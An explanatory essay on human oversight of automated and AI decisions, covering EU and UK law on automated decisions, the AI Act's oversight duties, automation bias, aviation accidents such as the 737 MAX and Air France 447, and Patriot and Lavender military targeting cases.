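In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Companies and regulators had argued about whether automation can be "necessary" for a contract when a person could make the same decision. The proposal would settle this in the companies' favour, so a bank could automate its loan decisions even if it had enough officers to make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

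The proposal seems to have lost support among the member states. By March 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* don't mention automated decisions, which is consistent with the March draft, though they could have left out a small change. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the original Article 22 still applies for now.

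The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the old rule, which matched the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organisations can now automate significant decisions on nearly any lawful ground, including their own legitimate interests, unless the decision uses sensitive data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

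The change probably matters less to banks, which could already rely on the contract exception, than to organisations that have no contract with the person, which might include companies that screen tenants for landlords. The British law is clearer than the EU's in one respect, because it defines a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new act.

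### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 mainly helps people after a computer has made a decision, and it doesn't cover systems that only advise. The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover both systems that decide and systems that advise if their use is high-risk, as in recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system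 safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The amendments of July 2026 kept this duty, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, an auditor could check how often each overseer disagreed with the system and whether the overseers had time to read the files.

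A reviewer also needs time and protection from penalties, and Article 26 mentions neither. An inspector could reasonably treat both as part of "support". But the article lets deployers organise their own resources, so a company might claim to comply while giving a trained employee four hundred files a day. naviHealth's coordinators apparently had the competence and authority to approve a longer stay, but reportedly risked discipline if they did so too often.

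The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out a face from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This puts two humans in the loop, whereas Article 14 otherwise allows a human on the loop. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because a false match has serious consequences. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator.

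The value of a second check depends on how independent it is. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of the system's false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person usually agrees with the first, the figure will be much closer to 20%. Even independent reviewers may make the same mistake when two faces look alike. A second check also means losing more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them, together they will reject almost 10%. That is acceptable if a false match could lead to an arrest.

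EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can do some of the worst and least reversible harm. Even then, police who search recorded footage can't make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both new dates. The Act also has a grace period for some existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

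### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others protected officials' discretion or required meaningful human input. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies assume they can, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. His experiments with Yiling Chen also found that people couldn't judge the accuracy of a risk score.

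His second objection is that human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will always have the final say. If the official then fails to catch an error, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame her.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first objection. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, while others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests above fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when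 to override a recommendation.

This study is better evidence than a study of students would be, because the participants did similar work for a living. But it tested an error that is especially hard to catch one case at a time. If a system slightly favours men, each recommendation can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though the professionals' own biases still affected them. A company worried about discrimination should therefore fix the system before it trains people to resist its recommendations.

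People sometimes catch errors, so Green's claim is too strong if it means that they never do. Allegheny County's hotline staff noticed when a fault lowered a family's risk score, because they could see records the tool had missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no comparable source to check against. Whether oversight works therefore depends on the type of error and on what the reviewer can see, which is a good reason to test oversight.

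### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a deployer assign oversight to a trained and authorised person without showing that this person catches errors.

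*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that verifying oversight with a checklist may be ineffective. Regulators could instead test reviewers in realistic conditions, but this costs more and has to be done separately for each use.

Testing whether human review improves decisions need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and both kinds of error are equally serious. Reviewers then correct more errors than they introduce only if their catch rate is more than 19 times their false-alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 2% of correct decisions exceeds that threshold, with a ratio of 30. To show this with reasonable confidence, an institution would need a test with about 200 wrong decisions and 2,000 correct ones. At two minutes per decision, that is about 73 hours of work, which several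 reviewers could share. This is a small expense for a system that will make decisions for years.

A test before deployment can still overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who know they are being tested will pay more attention, and errors are easier to miss when they are rarer than in the test. Reviewers may also come to rely on the system after a few months. An institution would therefore need to repeat the test during normal work by occasionally inserting cases with known answers.

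Green's requirement for public approval is harder to apply to private companies. His article concerns governments, where voters have a claim to decide which systems officials use. A bank's customers have no similar vote, so a regulator would have to examine the evidence on their behalf.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Human review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the average decision more accurate. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in algorithmic systems can also give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected and take responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles a person should have, because each requires different powers and training. Binns's argument for individual justice also supports having a person who will listen.

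The right to contest a decision is the best answer to Green, partly because it improves accuracy in a way that routine checking doesn't. Applicants know facts about their own lives that the system lacks, and people who have been wronged are more likely to complain. Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 applicants, including 50 it should have accepted. If 40% of those 50 complain, compared with 4% of the others, the reviewer sees 20 wrong refusals and 38 correct ones. To fix more errors than she introduces, she must reverse wrong refusals at more than 1.9 times the rate at which she reverses correct ones. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would need a ratio of more than 19. Even a mediocre reviewer could meet the lower threshold, especially if applicants bring evidence such as payslips.

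Green's objection is therefore weaker against the right to intervention in Article 22 than against the AI Act's reliance on overseers who watch every case. But 30 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants in the example never complain, so the right does not help them. In practice, the share who contest may be much smaller than the example's 40%, as it was under Robodebt.

The argument from accountability is weaker. Knowing which official made a decision is useful because she can explain it and a court can question her. But she should answer for an error only if she had a realistic chance of catching it. If she had ten seconds and a manager who discouraged disagreement, responsibility should lie with whoever designed her job. A law could make this explicit by holding the deployer liable for the system's errors whether or not an employee approved them. This would give the deployer a financial reason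 to find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

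## Pilots and automatic flight controls

A pilot may have only seconds to override a machine's decision, while the reviewers that European law relies on usually have hours or days. For most of an airline flight, computers steer while two pilots watch, so the pilots are on the loop. This saves fuel, and automation has also made flying much safer. But pilots rarely need to step in, and when they do, something has usually already gone wrong.

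### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails, which is hard because automation makes people worse at both tasks.

A practised operator who takes over manual control brings the process smoothly to a new level, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects back and forth. The unpractised operator may then be unable to tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

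Monitoring an automatic system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen.

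Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned through manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

### Automation bias in the simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared how people performed the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to do so directly. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events during the flights.

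Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Skitka, in *Automation*, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
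| Missed events, out of 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

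The aid still improved the students' overall score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. But the aid alone would have been right 88 times, so their supervision added less than one correct response per hundred events. The students corrected about 47% of the aid's errors but erred on about 5.6% of the events it had handled correctly. The ratio of those two rates is 8.3, just above the 7.3 required by the break-even condition for a system with a 12% error rate.

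Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

In a later experiment with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, Skitka found no benefit from having a second person. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so an undistracted partner might have helped more. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no detectable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many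 events that the aid failed to announce. The AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of this bias may therefore help them more with questioning false alarms than with noticing missing ones.

### How well pilots still fly by hand

The evidence on pilots' manual skill only partly supports Bainbridge. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in a NASA-led study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots remained good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, concluded that automation erodes fine control. The second study was much larger, but a landing approach tests precise handling more than the ability to work out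 what has gone wrong.

More recent evidence is worrying but less systematic. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a presentation by the training consultant Sunjoo Advani. At one airline, 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though this didn't necessarily lead to bad landings. Advani also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level without the computer's assistance. He surveyed managers at just over 20 airlines about training but didn't test pilots, so his survey can't show how common such problems are.

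The survey helps explain why pilots don't practise more. Airlines record flight data to detect unsafe flying, and some pilots avoid manual flying because they fear the data will show them making a mistake. Less experienced pilots practise least. Some airlines discourage or prohibit manual practice on passenger flights. Training doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of practice, because it increasingly emphasises managing automated systems over basic handling, according to a study described in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

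Regulators have mostly responded with advice. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), makes recommendations that airlines do not have to follow. A study for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, also raised concerns about how airlines treat manual flight, according to *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence*, a paper that the United States and the pilots' federation IFALPA presented to ICAO's assembly in 2025.

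### Hard and soft limits

Aircraft makers also have to decide whether a pilot may push an aircraft beyond the safety limits programmed into its computer. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send a request to a computer, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus sets hard limits in normal operation, which it calls Normal Law. The computer won't roll the aircraft past 67 degrees or let the pilot raise the nose so far that the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift, which is called a stall. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that when Airbus introduced the system in the 1980s, an aviation expert promised that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

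Boeing uses soft limits on its fly-by-wire 777 and 787. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and rely on the computer to stop the aircraft from stalling. With soft limits, she has to judge for herself how far to pull. Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with forces beyond the aircraft's design limits, and everyone survived. But modern limits might well have prevented the dive.

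Pilots can override a soft limit by using more force on the controls, but they can't override a hard one. The choice between them depends on whether a pilot is more likely to exceed a limit by mistake or a computer to enforce one by mistake. A soft limit is a sensible compromise if pilots push hardest when they have a good reason, but frightened pilots push hard too. A computer can wrongly enforce a hard limit if its data is false. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice because its computer mistook false readings for an approaching stall. The first time, the aircraft didn't respond to the captain's stick for about two seconds, and the incident injured more than 100 people. Accident rates don't show which approach is safer, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators.

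### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 is an older design with largely mechanical controls. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS caused two crashes and was unrelated to Boeing's soft limits.

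Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which saved airlines money and made the aircraft easier to sell. Its pilot manuals didn't describe MCAS. The pilots and passengers who bore the risk therefore didn't know that Boeing had delegated some control of the aircraft to software.

MCAS used data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, the software tilted the stabiliser for about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse this with electric switches on their control columns, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted automatic stabiliser movements on earlier 737s, didn't interrupt MCAS.

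The full override was a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The pilots had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, hold the nose up, and flip two cut-out switches between the seats. This cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and begin to counter the movement within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees of a possible 2.5. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

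On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. The false reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight control, to push the nose down. It also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' displays show different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to his first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser moving on its own, without the other warnings that a failed sensor would produce. Boeing had therefore tested how well pilots carry out a procedure when they can easily tell which one they need.

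The override had worked the evening before, when another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure, but this didn't prevent a second crash on 10 March 2019, which killed all 157 people on board an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew used the cut-out switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS movement. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast, partly because the engines were still at take-off power. The air pressed so hard on the stabiliser that the pilots couldn't turn the trim wheel. It appears from the flight data that they switched the power back on to use the electric controls, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

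US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree, and act only once per event. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling on the column, and they train for it in a simulator. The new design depends much less on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly and correctly, which is a better remedy than asking them to react faster.

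### Überlingen

Pilots were right to fight the automation in the MAX crashes, but one crew should have obeyed it before the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems exchange signals and issue an instruction to climb to one crew and to descend to the other.

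The Swiss air traffic controller was working alone at two screens during maintenance that had disabled part of his warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but followed the controller, while the 757's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

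The rules did not make clear which instruction pilots should follow, and two Japanese airliners had nearly collided for a similar reason 17 months earlier. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

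This rule makes sense even if TCAS doesn't always give better instructions than a controller, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know what instructions it has given. The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, because he had told only one to descend. They collided because one crew followed him and the other followed TCAS. A pilot's discretion can be dangerous here even if her own decision looks reasonable, since its safety depends on what the other crew does.

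### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered cloud over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computer also switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law, under which it no longer prevented a stall. The captain was on his rest break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the plane manually without reliable speed readings.

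One of the pilots pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. He needed to lower the nose to recover, but he mostly kept pulling back. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, but it eventually reached 41. The aircraft fell into the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to see. The two sidesticks aren't connected, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the readings became so extreme that the computer treated them as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall.

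These pilots had the authority and height they needed to recover, but they lacked an accurate picture of what was happening, as Bainbridge had predicted for anyone who takes over suddenly. Elish adds that both co-pilots had flown mainly Airbus aircraft, where they spent more time monitoring than flying. The French investigators' 2012 report blamed a combination of the crew's actions, their training and the way the aircraft presented information. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

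### Blaming the nearest person

Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. American news reports on Air France 447 concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A typical CNN report mentioned the blocked tubes, but didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already known about the problem. US regulations add to the effect by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

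Her other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators made a harmful override by shutting off emergency pumps that had started automatically. They thought the system had too much water, but the reactor was losing water, and the control room had no direct display of the level. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters.

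The claim only partly fits Air France 447. The co-pilots made the fatal mistake, and better-prepared pilots could have recovered, so they bear some of the blame. But it would be wrong to blame only them, because another crew with the same training and displays might have done the same.

In April 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. But investigators soon turned to the plane's design, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator about MCAS, the plane's automatic flight control software. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

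In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. But the official investigation also criticised the controller's company for letting one person work alone at night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers.

People therefore seem quick to blame the nearest operator, but the blame doesn't always last. Elish expects this mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already found the software fault by the time the story broke. Her cases can't show how common the pattern is, because she chose them to illustrate it. A better test would compare early news coverage with final investigation reports for a large sample of accidents.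 Early blame can still do harm if it delays a repair. The second MAX crash came less than five months after the first, while Boeing was still relying on pilots to follow the procedure.

### Making an override possible in seconds

A crew needs to know in advance whose instruction prevails. With TCAS it is the machine's, and with MCAS it is now the pilot's. Which is better depends on whether the pilot can get information that the machine lacks. A pilot can compare several instruments when one sensor fails, but can't see the instructions that another aircraft's crew is receiving from its system. Designers must also ensure that two pilots can't give conflicting commands without noticing.

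The crew also needs to see what the system is doing and when it has stopped. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. This happened on the China Airlines 747, where the autopilot steered against the pull of a failing engine until the captain disconnected the autopilot. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But too many warnings can also confuse a crew, and the Lion Air and Air France crews received so many that the important facts were hard to pick out. A useful display would show the crew which reading is unreliable, which protection they have lost and what the computer is still controlling.

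Designers should measure how long ordinary pilots take to respond to realistic, unexpected warnings, and then design for the slower pilots. If an average crew takes 5 seconds and a slow one takes 15, a system that becomes unrecoverable after 10 will pass a test based on averages, but the slow crew will respond too late to save the aircraft. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build the system if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

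Practice can shorten the response, but only for skills that pilots use. Simulators are the right place to rehearse stalls and failed sensors, which would be too dangerous to try with passengers on board. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so crews also need practice in diagnosing unfamiliar ones. For basic handling, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. An airline could similarly let pilots fly by hand in good weather and light traffic, and agree not to discipline them for small deviations in the flight data.

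## Human control over the use of weapons

For decades, armed forces have let machines fire at incoming missiles because a crew under attack may have very little time to respond. A weapon is usually called autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The person who activates it may therefore not know what it will strike or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. According to ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American defence systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all operate autonomously under set conditions.

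A missile that appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, will arrive in 50 seconds. If the enemy fires ten at once, an officer who needs ten seconds to judge each one can judge only five before they hit. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, is a critic of how the Army used the Patriot, but he accepts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that defence against such an attack needs a high level of automation.

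Letting an automated system decide when to fire on incoming missiles benefits the people those missiles would hit, and the intended targets are unmanned. The risk falls on anyone whose aircraft the system mistakes for a missile.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches its own missiles at them. Its crew sees the computers' output as icons on a screen, according to a 2005 description in MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

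Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistaking one object for another is much easier. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But shooting down ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In 1992 he warned the Army about relying on automatic mode, but it went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

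### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen indicated that a missile was heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

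The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded "friend or foe" signal, had a fault that the cockpit probably didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

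The crew had the authority to hold fire, and doing so would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice recognising false alarms. They also believed they were the target. US Central Command concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

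Commanders then kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. With no ballistic missile to find, the Patriot's missile detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its seeker and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

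Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Each one's report made the others more confident. But if radar interference caused the false track, the two batteries' agreement may have been much weaker evidence than it seemed.

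The accounts also differ about blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Neither account gives the time the operators had to abort it. If Hawley is right about the order, the second look failed because one command both prepared the launchers and removed the last barrier to firing. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

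### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

Of the Patriots' 11 engagements, two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000, but when real missiles are this rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft makes an alarm unreliable. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to use some of its minute to check.

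By the break-even condition, overriding engagements would have reduced errors if the catch rate was more than 4.5 times the false-alarm rate. That condition weights the two errors equally, but a ballistic missile that gets through can kill far more people than are in one aircraft. The Tornado was an easier case because the supposed missile threatened the battery itself, so waiting would have put mainly its crew at risk.

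The board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more information between air-defence units and giving operators more oversight and control. The Royal Air Force's commander recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. Several of these measures would prevent the wrong icon from appearing, which is more dependable than expecting a crew to doubt it. ARI argues similarly that weapons should be certified before the military buys them, because designers largely determine what an operator can later oversee.

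After the second incident, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests. American law had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, this often meant little more than having somebody at the console, and a badly trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can stay vigilant through what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

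### Lavender and the choice of targets

When an army chooses whom to attack, it usually has more than a minute. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to select people in Gaza for killing. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he didn't name. The military denied the central claims:

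| | What the officers alleged | What the Israeli military replied |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 people | It uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, only a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Human review | An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly checking that he was a man | Analysts must independently examine whether each target is legitimate |
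| Civilian deaths | Early in the war, the rules allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant | It assesses every strike individually and doesn't attack if the expected harm is excessive |

Nobody outside the military has been able to settle the dispute by examining the military's records. The two descriptions of the system overlap, because software that combines intelligence about people can also rank them. The more important disagreement is about the review. A military rule may require an independent examination that officers don't carry out, and six officers may not have seen how every unit worked. Timed logs would show how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

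The officers said that Lavender was right about 90% of the time in an early sample, and that the people it wrongly identified included police officers, rescue workers and people who shared a militant's name. If, as alleged, the reviewers checked only that the target was a man, they would have caught almost none of these errors.

There was also no incoming missile to explain the haste. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers could finish the longer review in roughly 39 eight-hour days. Ten minutes may still be too little to justify killing someone, but commanders clearly had time for more than 20 seconds. A delay may lose the chance to strike a militant who moves, but an army that wants many targets quickly creates much of its own time pressure.

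Other forces may now face the same pressure. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Those totals don't show how carefully people checked each target.

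### Arguments for a required human decision

Some people object to autonomous killing even if the machine never hits the wrong person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines, which have no morality and can't die, shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing a person violates his dignity if no human has considered whether he should live.

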